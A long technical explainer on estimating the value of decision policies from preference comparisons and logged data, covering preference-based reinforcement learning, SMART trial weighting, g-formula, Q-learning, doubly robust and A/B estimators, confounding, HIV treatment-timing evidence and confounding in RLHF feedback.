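Zhang and Ying's later algorithm, Sign-SZPO, does not require the judge's noise model. The judge compares batches of $M$ runs from the original policy and a randomly changed copy, and the majority of $N$ such verdicts determines whether the parameters move in the direction of the change or the opposite way. The algorithm assumes only that a larger difference in average return makes the better batch more likely to win, and that the judge treats both sides alike. It may fail to distinguish policies whose values differ by less than about $H/\sqrt{M}$. The random change therefore has to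 be large enough to make the copy distinguishable from the original, but not too large, because the slope may differ further away.

They tested both algorithms on two simulated robots, with a program as the judge. Each update used one pair of runs and one verdict. When the judge followed the Bradley-Terry model, as ZPG assumes, ZPG's final policy earned 1,734 on a running robot and Sign-SZPO's earned 1,589. When the judge's chance of preferring a run instead rose linearly with the difference in return, ZPG fell to 1,346 and Sign-SZPO only to 1,542. A method that first learned a reward model earned about 9 and −37 under the two judges, respectively. The pattern was similar on the other robot, a hopper, except that the two algorithms scored almost the same under the Bradley-Terry judge. Single runs were enough partly because these robots' movements involve little chance, so the experiment did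 not test the benefit of larger batches.

### How the guarantees compare

The guarantees measure different things and rest on different assumptions:

| Method | The judge compares | What the bound covers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSAD | Batches that differ in one action | Episodes needed to find the best policy | Limited numbers of states and actions; error-free judge; large enough batches |
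| PEPS | Single runs that differ in one action | Comparisons and steps needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the best value | Limited numbers of states and actions; winning margin at least proportional to the gap in value; larger gaps give larger margins |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Single runs of two policies | Total shortfall while learning | Known features; weighted sum; Bradley-Terry judge |
| ZPG | Single runs of a policy and its altered copy | Squared slope of the value function | Known noise model; value changes smoothly with the parameters |
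| Sign-SZPO | Batches from a policy and its altered copy | Slope of the value function | Larger differences win more often; value changes smoothly with the parameters |

The number of comparisons PEPS needs scales with the number of actions, $A$, rather than with $A^3$ as in BSAD, but its assumption about winning margins rules out the rare large payoffs described earlier. BSAD can handle such payoffs with large batches, but only if the judge averages each batch correctly. ZPG and Sign-SZPO work with large neural networks, but a slope near zero does not guarantee a good policy, since it may mean only that no small change would help.

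## Estimating a rule's value from data gathered under other rules

Most of the methods described so far run a policy to judge it, so every new policy needs new episodes. Biostatisticians can rarely do this, because a trial of a single regime can take years. Instead, they reuse each participant's record for every regime that matches the treatment the participant received. The same approach lets a developer use episodes from an older policy to estimate how a new one would perform.

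### Reweighting a two-stage trial

Suppose a trial gives 200 people treatment A or treatment B by the toss of a coin. People who respond stay on their first treatment, and a second coin toss gives each non-responder either C or D. Seewald, Kidwell and colleagues (2020), in *Sample size considerations for comparing dynamic treatment regimens*, describe this as perhaps the most common kind of SMART. The 100 people who started on A turn out as follows, with higher outcomes being better:

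| Group | People | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to A | 40 | 80 |
| Did not respond, then got C | 30 | 60 |
| Did not respond, then got D | 30 | 50 |

The value of the regime "A, then C if A fails" is the average outcome if everyone followed it. Seventy people received treatment that matches the regime: the 40 responders and the 30 non-responders who got C. Their plain average, 71.4, is too high an estimate. The regime would give C to all 60 non-responders, but only half of them got it, so responders make up 57% of the matching group instead of 40%.

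The remedy is to count each person in inverse proportion to the chance of having received that treatment. A responder to A had one chance in two of matching the regime, which is the chance of getting A at the start. A non-responder also had to get C on the second toss, which makes one chance in four. Responders therefore get a weight of 2 and non-responders a weight of 4:

$$\frac{2 \cdot 40 \cdot 80 + 4 \cdot 30 \cdot 60}{2 \cdot 40 + 4 \cdot 30} = \frac{13{,}600}{200} = 68$$

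The same calculation gives 62 for "A, then D". The plain averages, 71.4 and 67.1, overstate both values and understate the gap between them. For randomization probabilities other than one half, *Optimal allocation to treatments in a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* weights responders by $1/p_1$ and non-responders by $1/(p_1 p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of being assigned the first and second treatments.

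To get all the estimates from one regression, analysts usually copy each responder's row in the dataset. They label one copy with one follow-up treatment and the second with the other, as *Inverse probability weighted estimation of dynamic treatment regimen means* explains, although the responder received neither. The standard error calculation must then account for both rows coming from the same person.

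A coding agent could produce the same kind of data by tossing a coin to choose between retrying and asking after each failed attempt. Tasks where the first attempt worked would count once towards both rules, and the others would count twice towards the rule they matched.

### Why the two estimates move together

The 40 responders count towards both "A, then C" and "A, then D". If they happened to do unusually well, both estimates would be too high. To see how much this matters, let outcomes within each group have a standard deviation of 10. The responders' average then has a variance of 100/40 = 2.5, and the average of each group of 30 has a variance of about 3.33. Responders make up 0.4 of each estimate and non-responders 0.6, so the variance of each estimate is

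$$0.4^2 \times 2.5 + 0.6^2 \times 3.33 = 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6$$

The first term comes entirely from people whom the two estimates share, so it is also their covariance, and the correlation between them is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. The variance of the difference is

$$1.6 + 1.6 - 2 \times 0.4 = 2.4$$

which gives a standard error of 1.55. An analyst who forgot the covariance would get 1.79. The responders cancel out of the difference altogether, since it equals the share of non-responders times the gap between C and D, or 0.6 × 10 = 6. That share is itself uncertain, because another sample of 100 people might contain 35 or 45 responders. Allowing for this raises the standard error to about 1.6, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.8 to 9.2.

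The SMART needs far fewer people because its regimes share participants. If the 200 people had been split from the start into four groups of 50, one per regime, the difference between these two regimes would have had a standard error of 3.2. Matching the SMART's precision with separate groups would take about 194 people per regime.

Regimes that start with different treatments have no participants in common, so none of the sampling error cancels when we compare them. Seewald and colleagues work out the sample size for this case. With a response rate of 40%, and under some assumptions about variances, a SMART needs 1.6 times as many people as a two-arm trial of those two regimes. To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power, the SMART needs 559 people and the two-arm trial needs 349. A trial with a separate arm for each of the four regimes would need 698 for the same precision,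 so the SMART still needs fewer people if researchers want to compare all four.

Weighting by the proportions that actually occurred is better than weighting by the probabilities the trial intended. Suppose the second coin toss had sent 35 non-responders to C and 25 to D, with the same group averages as before. Weights of 2 and 4 would then put the regimes at 67.3 and 63.3, a gap of only 3.9 (computed before rounding). Replacing the intended one half with the observed 35/60 and 25/60 restores 68 and 62. *Bayesian integration G-formula for platform SMART designs allowing for adding new treatments* (Wang, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives a variance formula for the intended weights. With the roles of responders and non-responders exchanged to fit this example, the formula leads to a standard error of 2.2 for the difference, compared with 1.6 for the observed proportions.

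Ellison and colleagues used weights of 2 and 4 in their diet trial. For the higher-carbohydrate diet, they estimated a weight loss of 8.25 kg with the eight-hour eating window as the back-up and 2.30 kg with exercise as the back-up. For the lower-carbohydrate diet, the estimates were 2.65 kg with the eating window and 8.15 kg with exercise. They call these figures preliminary because the trial was too small to compare the four regimes.

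The figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The gap between two regimes with the same diet should equal the share of non-responders times the gap between the two counselled groups. About half of the people on the higher-carbohydrate diet were non-responders, so a 6 kg gap between the regimes implies a gap of nearly 12 kg between the groups. On the other diet, the implied gap is about 9 kg in the opposite direction. Weight changes among non-responders would then have a standard deviation of at least 5 kg, but the paper reports 3.49 kg. Ellison and colleagues adjusted their estimates for sex, but that could hardly explain so large a discrepancy, so the regime estimates probably contain an error.

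### Four estimators and what each requires

The weighted average extends to any number of decisions. Let $H_k$ be a person's history before decision $k$, $A_k$ the treatment given, and $d_k(H_k)$ the treatment that regime $d$ prescribes. With outcome $Y$, the *inverse probability weighting* estimate is

$$\hat V(d) = \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\mathbb{1}\{A_{k,i} = d_k(H_{k,i})\}}{P(A_{k,i} \mid H_{k,i})}$$

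The numerator is 1 if the treatment matches the regime and 0 otherwise, so one mismatch removes the person from the estimate. For a policy that chooses at random, the numerator is instead the probability that the policy assigns to the action taken.

Tsiatis and Davidian (2024), in *A Generalized Logrank-type Test for Comparison of Treatment Regimes*, set out the assumptions behind such estimates:

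- *Consistency*: the outcome we observe is the one the person would have had if the regime had prescribed the same treatments.
- *Sequential randomization*: among people with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would do under each option.
- *Positivity*: every treatment the regime might prescribe had some chance of being given to people with that history.

A SMART guarantees the last two by design. When the probabilities are unknown, as they are for doctors' ordinary decisions, analysts have to estimate them and assume that the records contain everything that influenced the choice.

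Tsiatis and Davidian use the weights to compare the time until an event such as a relapse. Their weights change over time. A patient's record counts towards every regime with the same first treatment until the patient reaches the second decision, so a patient who relapses before then never has to be assigned to one follow-up or the other.

The *g-formula* needs no weights. It predicts what would happen at each stage and averages over the possibilities:

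$$V(d) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid a_1)\; \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid a_1, r, d_2(a_1, r)\right]$$

where $a_1$ is the first treatment and $r$ is the response to it. For "A, then C" this is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 60 = 68, the same as before. With two kinds of response, the averages can come straight from the table. If the history includes age, weight and a dozen test results, hardly any two people share one, and the analyst has to fit models of how patients progress and how they end up. The estimate is only as good as those models.

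Wang and colleagues adapt the g-formula to trials that add new treatments while they are running. Their example is SNAP, a trial for *Staphylococcus aureus* bloodstream infections. It randomizes responders again to decide whether they can switch to oral antibiotics. People who enrolled before a new drug arrived still provide information about the older regimes. Pooling them with later participants makes the estimates more precise, but it introduces bias if patients or standard care have changed since. The method therefore treats the earlier data as prior information instead of pooling it fully or discarding it. A developer who wants to reuse recordings from before an agent's last update faces the same choice.

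*Q-learning* looks for the best regime instead of evaluating one chosen in advance. It works backwards:

1. Fit a model that predicts the final outcome from the full history and the last treatment.
2. For each person, find the last treatment with the highest predicted outcome, and record that prediction.
3. Fit a model that predicts the recorded value from the earlier history and the treatment before. Repeat until the first decision.

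In the example, C looks better than D for people who did not respond to A, so each of them gets a value of 60 and each responder keeps 80. The average for starting with A is 68, and the analyst compares this with the average for starting with B. If step 2 used a fixed regime's choice instead of the best one, the procedure would evaluate that regime.

Each of these models has to be right, because the later ones supply the data for the earlier ones. Taking the best of several noisy predictions also makes the estimates too high. If C and D were equally good, the larger of the two group averages would exceed their true average by about 1.0 on average, which would add about 0.6 to the estimated value of starting with A.

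*Deformed Q-learning for High-Dimensional Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Cheng, Chen and Wang, 2026) addresses a further difficulty, using sepsis treatment as an example. Doctors repeatedly adjust doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, and the final outcome is whether the patient survives. A model of survival must be nonlinear to keep its predictions between 0 and 1, which makes the models for earlier stages awkward to specify. Cheng and colleagues pass the log-odds of survival, instead of the probability, from later stages to earlier ones. This allows simpler models but changes the goal. Suppose one first treatment always leads to a 90% chance of survival, while another leads to 99.9% or 70% with equal probability. The first has the higher average survival, 90% against 85%, but the second has the higher average log-odds. They prove a limit on how much average survival their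 method can lose in this way.

The *doubly robust* estimator combines weighting with a model of the outcome. For a single decision it is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m(H_i) + \frac{\mathbb{1}\{A_i = d(H_i)\}}{\hat p(A_i \mid H_i)}\left(Y_i - \hat m(H_i)\right)\right]$$

where $\hat m(H_i)$ is the predicted outcome if the person followed the rule, and $\hat p$ is the estimated chance of the treatment the person received. The first term predicts for everyone. The second uses the people who did follow the rule to correct the prediction.

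If all 60 non-responders got C, their average outcome would be 60. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 55 for everyone. The 30 people who actually got C did 5 better than predicted, and each counts double because they are half the group, so the correction adds 5 and the estimate is 60. If the model is right but we wrongly believe that 60% of people got C, the correction is zero and the estimate is still 60. If we make both mistakes, the estimate is 55 + (0.5/0.6) × 5 = 59.2. The remaining error of 0.8 is the model's error of 5 multiplied by the weight's relative error of one sixth. Artman and colleagues describe the general property that the estimates are unbiased if either the outcome model or the assignment probabilities are right.

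In a randomized trial the assignment probabilities are known, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor, and a good model makes it more precise. *Adaptive Randomization Methods for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2024) uses these estimators for trials that send more of each week's new participants to the regimes that have done best so far. Because the probabilities change during such a trial, each person's weight has to use the ones in force when that person enrolled.

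*Efficient and Robust Approaches for Analysis of SMARTs* (Montoya, Kosorok and colleagues, 2022) applies a doubly robust method to ADAPT-R, a trial with 1,809 people starting HIV treatment in Kenya. Each person first got text messages, transport vouchers for attending on time, or standard counselling. Those who then missed care were assigned to one of three ways of bringing them back. Those who did not miss care were assigned to continue or stop their messages or vouchers, if they had them. The trial therefore contains 15 embedded regimes. Someone who started with messages and then missed care had a one in nine chance of getting the treatments they received, so their weight is 9. Among people who did not miss care, the weight is 6 for someone who had messages and 3 for someone on standard counselling. The outcome was whether the person was alive with the virus suppressed after two years.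 Using machine learning to predict outcomes from information such as age, clinic and blood tests made the estimates substantially more precise than weighting alone.

| Method | What has to be right, besides the three assumptions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | Chance of each treatment, given the history | Large weights make it noisy |
| g-formula | Models of how patients progress and of the final outcome | Errors in the models cause bias |
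| Q-learning | Model of the outcome or later value at every stage | Errors carry back, and taking the best option inflates values |
| Doubly robust | Either the treatment probabilities or the outcome models | Still noisy if weights are large, and biased if both are wrong |

### How distance and length add noise

The precision of a weighted estimate depends on how much the new rule differs from the one that produced the data. Suppose each record contains ten decisions, each made by coin toss. A fixed rule would match all ten decisions in only one record in 1,024 on average. A dataset of 10,000 records would therefore contain about ten usable for estimating that rule's value, each with a weight of 1,024.

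Rules that choose at random lose precision more gradually. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the data and $\pi$ the one we want to evaluate. If the weights have no particular relation to the returns, one episode produced by $\pi$ is worth about as much as $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$ episodes produced by $\mu$. When the action probabilities are the same at every step, this number is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] = \left(\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\mu(a)}\right)^K$$

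where $K$ is the number of decisions. The table shows the result when the old policy picks each of two actions half the time:

| New policy's chance of the first action | 1 decision | 5 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 12 | about 20,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 32 | about 1 million |

Over 20 decisions, a small change to a policy is still easy to evaluate, but a large one is hopeless. Decisions where both policies act alike add nothing to the total, as with the responders, who had no second decision. If rewards arrive along the way, each can be weighted using only the decisions before it, which helps with early rewards but not with a result that comes at the end.

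The g-formula and Q-learning avoid large weights, but they cannot make up for missing data. Suppose the coding agent asked for help after only 10 of 500 failed attempts. Weighting would estimate the asking rule's value from those ten records, each weighted to represent 50 tasks, and the estimate would be visibly unreliable. A fitted model would predict the result of asking on all 500 tasks, and its estimate might look precise even though it relied on the same ten records and the model's assumptions about the other tasks. The model would still give an estimate if the agent had never asked, whereas weighting could not.

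### Predicting preferences for another model's replies

Developers of language models have a similar problem, because the replies in their large sets of human comparisons came from an older model. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use such data to estimate how often people would prefer a new policy's reply to the old one's.

Each record contains a prompt $X$, two replies $Y^{(1)}$ and $Y^{(2)}$ written by the old, or *reference*, policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a label $Z$ that is 1 if the judge preferred the first reply and 0 otherwise. The target is the new policy $\pi$'s win probability against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which does not depend on the size of each win.

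There are again two basic approaches. The direct one fits a model of which reply people prefer, draws new replies from $\pi$, and lets the model judge them against the old replies. The other reweights the existing labels:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[w(Y^{(1)})\,Z + w(Y^{(2)})\,(1 - Z)\right], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid X)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid X)}$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, and people prefer the first to the second 70% of the time. The reference policy gives each reply half the time, and the new policy gives the first one 80% of the time. The first reply then has a weight of 1.6 and the second a weight of 0.4. A pair with one of each reply contributes ½(1.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.62 on average, a pair with two copies of the first reply contributes 0.8, and a pair with two copies of the second contributes 0.2. These pairs make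 up a half, a quarter and a quarter of the data, so the estimate is 0.56. This is the new policy's correct win probability against the reference policy, even though all the judged replies came from the reference policy.

The doubly robust version starts from the direct estimate and uses the weights to correct it wherever the preference model mispredicted a real label. Xu and colleagues prove that its bias depends on the product of two errors, one in the preference model and one in the reference policy's probabilities. Ignoring constants, errors of 10% in each would leave a bias of about 1%. Developers may need this protection against both errors, because the replies in a public dataset often come from one or more models they do not have.

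They tested the estimator on film reviews. A small language model continued the opening words of a review, and an automatic classifier supplied the preferences, favouring positive reviews. A second policy, trained on those preferences, had a true win probability of 0.681 against the first. The researchers then deliberately broke one or both parts of the estimator by replacing the preference model with random numbers or taking the reference probabilities from a model that had never trained on reviews. In 500 simulations, the estimates improved steadily with more data if at least one part was right. With both wrong, the error was much larger and hardly shrank beyond 800 records.

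Xu and colleagues also trained policies to maximize the estimated win probability, with the usual penalty for diverging from the reference policy. When summarizing Reddit posts, these policies clearly beat both direct preference optimization and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for training against a reward model. In general conversation, the version with a Bradley-Terry preference model won 57% of its comparisons with PPO and did about as well as direct preference optimization. A version with a more flexible preference model did best. The language model GPT-4o-mini judged these comparisons, so they are indirect evidence about what people would prefer.

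The weights limit how much the two policies can differ. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. If the new policy makes each token in a 200-token reply only 5% more likely, the reply's weight is more than 17,000. Xu and colleagues cap the weights, which makes training stable but brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove. They acknowledge that variance may remain a problem when the two policies differ a lot. The method is therefore better suited to judging the next small update than a very different model.

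### Using unlabelled replies to reduce noise

Four of the same researchers use a related idea to get more out of a limited number of labels. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, start from the observation that a developer who has the reference policy can generate as many extra replies as desired, and lacks only people's judgements of them. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization, first trains a flexible auxiliary model to predict those judgements. It then fits the simpler model that will guide or become the final policy, using a loss with three parts:

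$$\tilde{L} = L(\text{human labels}) - L(\text{predicted labels, same pairs}) + L(\text{predicted labels, fresh pairs})$$

The last two parts are equal on average if the fresh pairs come from the same policy as the labelled ones, so mistakes in the predicted labels do not bias the result. But they differ in any particular dataset, and the difference reflects how unusual the labelled pairs are. If those pairs contain too many long replies, for example, the correction offsets much of the effect on the result.

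The gain depends on the simpler model being wrong, meaning that it cannot represent people's preferences exactly. The best fit is then a compromise that depends on the mix of reply pairs, and the extra replies help estimate that mix more precisely. If the model can represent the preferences exactly, every pair is consistent with the same parameters, so it hardly matters which pairs people labelled. Ye and colleagues prove that, with a known reference policy, a good auxiliary model and a large dataset, their method has lower variance when the simpler model is wrong and makes no difference when it is right.

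In their test with film reviews, where the maximum reward was 1, policies earned about 0.95 when both the auxiliary model and the reference policy were right, between 0.8 and 0.95 when only one was, and less than 0.8 when neither was. They then trained a policy on a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless conversation and compared it with nine other methods. Its replies won 78–81% of comparisons against direct preference optimization, depending on how random the word sampling was, and 53–64% against the strongest rival. They had built their method on a variant of direct preference optimization that did worse than the original, so the improvement probably came from the correction. For the summaries of Reddit posts, they had to use a reference policy that differed from the one that produced the data. With language models again as judges, the method still won more than half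 of its comparisons, but by a smaller margin.

### Tests between two similar policies

Developers can often run the new policy on at least some users. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly assigns each user to the old or new policy and compares the average results. If the new policy is a small update, it usually acts the same as the old one, and the results on those occasions add only noise to the comparison.

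Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, removes much of this noise by ignoring which policy a user was sent to. The test as a whole behaves like a single policy that mixes the other two:

$$\pi_0(a \mid x) = p\,\pi(a \mid x) + (1 - p)\,\pi'(a \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the situation and $p$ is the share of users who get the new policy $\pi$. The estimated difference in value is then

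$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i) - \pi'(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\,(y_i - \beta)$$

where $y_i$ is the result and $\beta$ is a constant chosen to reduce the variance. An action that both policies would take with the same probability gets a weight of zero. This is what happened to the responders in the comparison of "A, then C" with "A, then D".

An ordinary A/B test with an even split gives every result a weight of 2 or −2. If the old policy picks each of two actions half the time and the new one picks the first 60% of the time, this method's weights are only 0.18 and −0.22. If both actions' results are equally noisy, the variance from that noise falls by about 99%. With an even split, the weights can never exceed 2 in size, because the data always include runs from both policies. When data from the old policy alone are reused, one weight can reach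 the thousands. Jeunen proves that the method's variance is never higher than that of the ordinary comparison. If the two policies never take the same action, the two methods are identical.

How much it helps depends on which runs cause the noise. The coding agent's two rules act alike whenever the first attempt works, which happens half the time, and those runs would get a weight of zero. But those runs added little noise. Most of it comes from failed retries, which remain in the comparison, so the variance falls by only 12%. It would fall further if bugs differed so much in importance that successful fixes had very different returns.

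The best split of users between two policies may also be uneven. Jeunen simulated a cautious policy that takes one safe action 95% of the time and an exploratory one that spreads half of its choices over 100 actions. Sending 81% of users to the exploratory policy reduced the variance by 18% compared with an even split, because its varied choices take more data to evaluate. In another simulation, he added a model that predicts results, as in the doubly robust estimator, and trained it to be most accurate where the policies disagree. This reduced the variance by 75% compared with using no model, and by 8% compared with a model trained to be accurate everywhere.

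All of Jeunen's evidence comes from simulations, and he warns that the size of the savings will differ in practice. The method requires the exact probability of each action under both policies, and it assumes that a policy affects the result only through the recorded action. For a coding agent, the action would have to be everything the agent did during the task. Two versions of the agent might then assign quite different probabilities to the same long sequence of steps, even if they nearly always behaved alike, and the weights would move back towards 2 and −2.

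## Confounding in comparisons of policies

Weighting worked in the clinical trials because a coin toss had decided who got which treatment. In ordinary records, someone chose each action for a reason, and the reason often affects the result too. This confounding can make the worse of two policies look better, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't fix it.

### How the better policy can look worse

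Suppose a clinic sees 100 mild and 100 severe cases and can escalate any of them to a specialist. It escalates 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones. With invented success rates, the records look like this:

| | Escalated | Not escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 18 of 20 (0.90) | 64 of 80 (0.80) |
| Severe | 40 of 80 (0.50) | 8 of 20 (0.40) |
| All | 58 of 100 (0.58) | 72 of 100 (0.72) |

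Escalation does better on mild cases and on severe ones, yet the bottom row favours not escalating, because most of the escalated cases were severe and most of the others were mild. To compare "always escalate" with "never escalate", we need to know how each rule would do on the full mix of cases. With inverse probability weights, an escalated mild case counts five times and an escalated severe case 1.25 times, and the reverse holds for cases that stayed put:

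$$\frac{5 \cdot 18 + 1.25 \cdot 40}{200} = 0.70 \qquad\qquad \frac{1.25 \cdot 64 + 5 \cdot 8}{200} = 0.60$$

The same figures could come from a service that sends hard requests mostly to a large language model and easy ones mostly to a small one. The large model is better at both kinds of request, but its logged success rate is 58%, compared with 72% for the small model. If an overseer drew 100 runs at random from each model's log, the large model's batch would have the higher success rate only about 2% of the time. If the service had instead assigned requests by coin toss, the large model's batch would have the higher rate about 92% of the time. As the batches get larger, the first percentage approaches zero and the second approaches 100%.

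### The conditions for a valid comparison

Comparisons based on records need the same three conditions as the weighted estimates. As before, $H_k$ is the recorded history before decision $k$, $A_k$ is the action taken, and $d_k(H_k)$ is the action that policy $d$ requires. Let $Y(d)$ be the outcome a case would have if policy $d$ made every decision.

*Consistency* then takes this form:

$$\text{if } A_k = d_k(H_k) \text{ for every } k, \text{ then } Y = Y(d)$$

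This could fail at the clinic if "escalate" meant a phone call in some cases and a full handover in others. It could also fail because "always escalate" would double the specialists' workload, and the figure of 0.70 assumes they would do as well with 200 cases as with 100.

Sequential randomization means that there are *no unmeasured common causes* of the action and the outcome at any stage:

$$Y(d) \perp A_k \mid H_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

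The symbol $\perp$ means "is unrelated to", and the bar limits the comparison to cases with the same history. A rough record of the common cause may not be enough to rank the policies correctly. Suppose the clinic's files label severity correctly in 80% of cases, whatever the staff decided. Adjusting for that label gives "always escalate" a value of 0.61 and "never escalate" 0.69, so the worse rule still scores higher. The order changes only when the label is right more than about 91% of the time.

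*Positivity* requires some chance of every action the policy needs:

$$P(A_k = d_k(h) \mid H_k = h) > 0 \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ that the policy can lead to}$$

If the clinic had escalated every severe case, the records could not show how "never escalate" would work. They could still show that "escalate only severe cases" has a value of 0.65, because that rule never leaves a severe case with the clinic.

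### When earlier treatment changes later decisions

Analysts often control for a common cause in a regression. This can fail when a policy makes several decisions, because an earlier action may change the common cause, which then influences a later action.

Suppose doctors can give a drug at each of two visits. A coin toss decides who gets it at the first. At the second, the doctor measures a blood count, which is high in 80% of the patients who got the drug at the first visit and 40% of those who did not. The doctor then gives the drug to 80% of patients with a low count and 20% of those with a high one. Patients with a high count do well 80% of the time without the drug at the second visit and 90% with it. For patients with a low count, the figures are 40% and 50%.

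| Rule | True value | Plain average of matching records |
|---|---|---|
| Drug at both visits | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| First visit only | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Second visit only | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Never | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The plain averages make two doses look hardly better than none, because the second dose went mostly to patients who were doing badly. A regression that controls for the count removes this bias and correctly finds that the second dose adds 0.10. But the first dose works entirely by raising the count, so it appears to do nothing among patients with the same count. The regression therefore estimates the total benefit of two doses as 0.10 instead of 0.26.

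Controlling for the count can even make the first dose look harmful. Patients whose count is low despite the drug may be frailer, in ways nobody recorded, than patients whose count is low without it.

James Robins described this problem in 1986 in studies of workers exposed to harmful substances. Illness makes people leave such jobs, which affects their later exposure, but earlier exposure may have caused the illness. His g-formula adjusts for the count when assessing the second decision, but doesn't hold the count fixed when assessing the first. For two doses, it gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, which includes the first dose's effect on the count, and weighting gives the same answer.

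*Antiretroviral Therapy and Mortality in Rural South Africa* rejects ordinary adjustment for the same reason. Doctors there decided when to start HIV treatment partly based on a patient's CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that the virus destroys. A low count also signals a higher risk of death, and earlier treatment raises the count.

### When to start HIV treatment

For almost three decades, doctors disagreed about how far an HIV patient's CD4 count should fall before treatment begins. Each threshold defines a treatment regime, such as "start when the count drops below 350 cells per microlitre". *When to start antiretroviral treatment?* (Geffen and Low, 2017) traces how the evidence developed.

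Two large observational studies appeared in April 2009. One followed more than 17,000 patients in Canada and the United States and found substantially more deaths among those who let the count fall below 500 before starting treatment. Critics objected that its methods favoured early treatment, and an accompanying editorial warned that patients who chose to start early might have differed in other ways that improved survival. The other study, which used more than 21,000 patient records, found a disadvantage in waiting until the count was between 250 and 350 but no significant differences between the higher ranges, and argued for a threshold of 350. British and American guidelines then diverged on when to start treatment.

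*When to initiate combined antiretroviral therapy to reduce mortality and AIDS-defining illness* (2011), by the HIV-CAUSAL Collaboration, compared CD4 thresholds for starting treatment. It used dynamic marginal structural models, which apply weighting to compare regimes that respond to a patient's changing condition. According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, waiting until the CD4 count fell to 350 instead of starting at 500 was associated with nearly 40% more cases of AIDS or death, but not with more deaths.

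The START trial settled the question in 2015. Nearly 4,700 people with counts above 500 either began treatment at once or waited until the count fell to 350 or they needed treatment for another reason. Serious illness or death occurred in 42 people in the immediate group and 96 in the deferred group. The weighted analysis had therefore gotten the direction of the effect right. Its estimate and the trial's measure different effects, however, because the trial started treatment at higher counts and also included serious illnesses unrelated to AIDS. Before the trial's results came out, nobody could tell from the observational studies alone which of them to believe.

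START's main result compares the randomized groups as assigned. *The per-protocol effect of immediate versus deferred antiretroviral therapy initiation* reports that 30% of the deferred group began treatment earlier than the rules allowed. Randomization was therefore not enough to estimate what would have happened if everyone had followed the rules. That estimate required the g-formula and the assumption that the records include the reasons some people started early.

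A trial's result also applies only to the treatment it tested. The earlier Concorde trial, which began in 1988, compared immediate with deferred treatment when the only drug was AZT. Geffen and Low recount that 176 of 877 people in the immediate group died or developed AIDS, against 171 of 872 in the deferred group. Starting early had no detectable benefit with AZT, to which the virus soon became resistant, but it had a large benefit with the later drug combinations. A finding about the rule "send hard requests to the large model" could likewise stop being true when a developer replaces the model.

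*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 cases in which researchers had used observational data to imitate a specific trial. The estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with the trials' results. Among the 62 that imitated the trial's design more closely, the correlation was 0.83, and 87% differed from the trial's result by no more than chance would explain. These figures may somewhat overstate the agreement, since researchers who already know a trial's result can be drawn towards analyses that reproduce it. *Bringing credibility to observational research in critical care* describes two well-known failures, in which hormone therapy seemed to prevent heart disease and statins seemed to prevent cancer. When researchers specified the trial to imitate, both results agreed with the randomized evidence. Much of the error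 therefore came from the design of the analysis.

### Confounding in overseers' feedback

Feedback on language models has similar problems because users choose what to ask, and whatever leads them to ask it may also affect which reply they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply the three causal conditions to preference data and give the example of users with expert knowledge.

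Suppose experts prefer a detailed reply to a plain one 90% of the time and novices 30% of the time, whatever the question. If experts ask 80% of the technical questions and 20% of the simple ones, the detailed reply will be preferred in 78% of comparisons on technical questions and 42% on simple ones. A reward model trained without information about who is asking will learn to score detailed replies higher on technical questions. If many novices then start asking technical questions, the model will favour replies that most of them don't want.

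Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran experiments on two public datasets. UltraFeedback contains replies that GPT-4 rated for qualities such as truthfulness and following instructions. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers, some of whom wanted help while others tried to provoke harmful replies, so a worker's aim affected both the conversation and how they chose between replies. The experiments showed that reward models can attribute a preference to the wrong feature, and that such features are not limited to length and formatting, the biases that earlier work had mostly addressed. For example, if nearly every truthful reply in a dataset also follows the instructions well, it is hard to tell from the comparisons which quality people cared about.

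Methods that try to separate the causes of a preference from mere correlates made the models more robust. But these experiments used information about users' objectives, which the researchers acknowledge developers usually can't observe. They also conclude that changing a model's architecture has limited benefit when the data are uninformative.

Raters' knowledge matters as well as their aims. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's choices between replies. One model answered "Jacob Zuma" when asked who the president of South Africa is. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. A rater who knows the answer can judge accuracy, but one who doesn't has little to go on except length and tone. If knowledgeable raters mostly see one policy's replies and other raters mostly see the other's, raters will judge the two policies by different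 standards.

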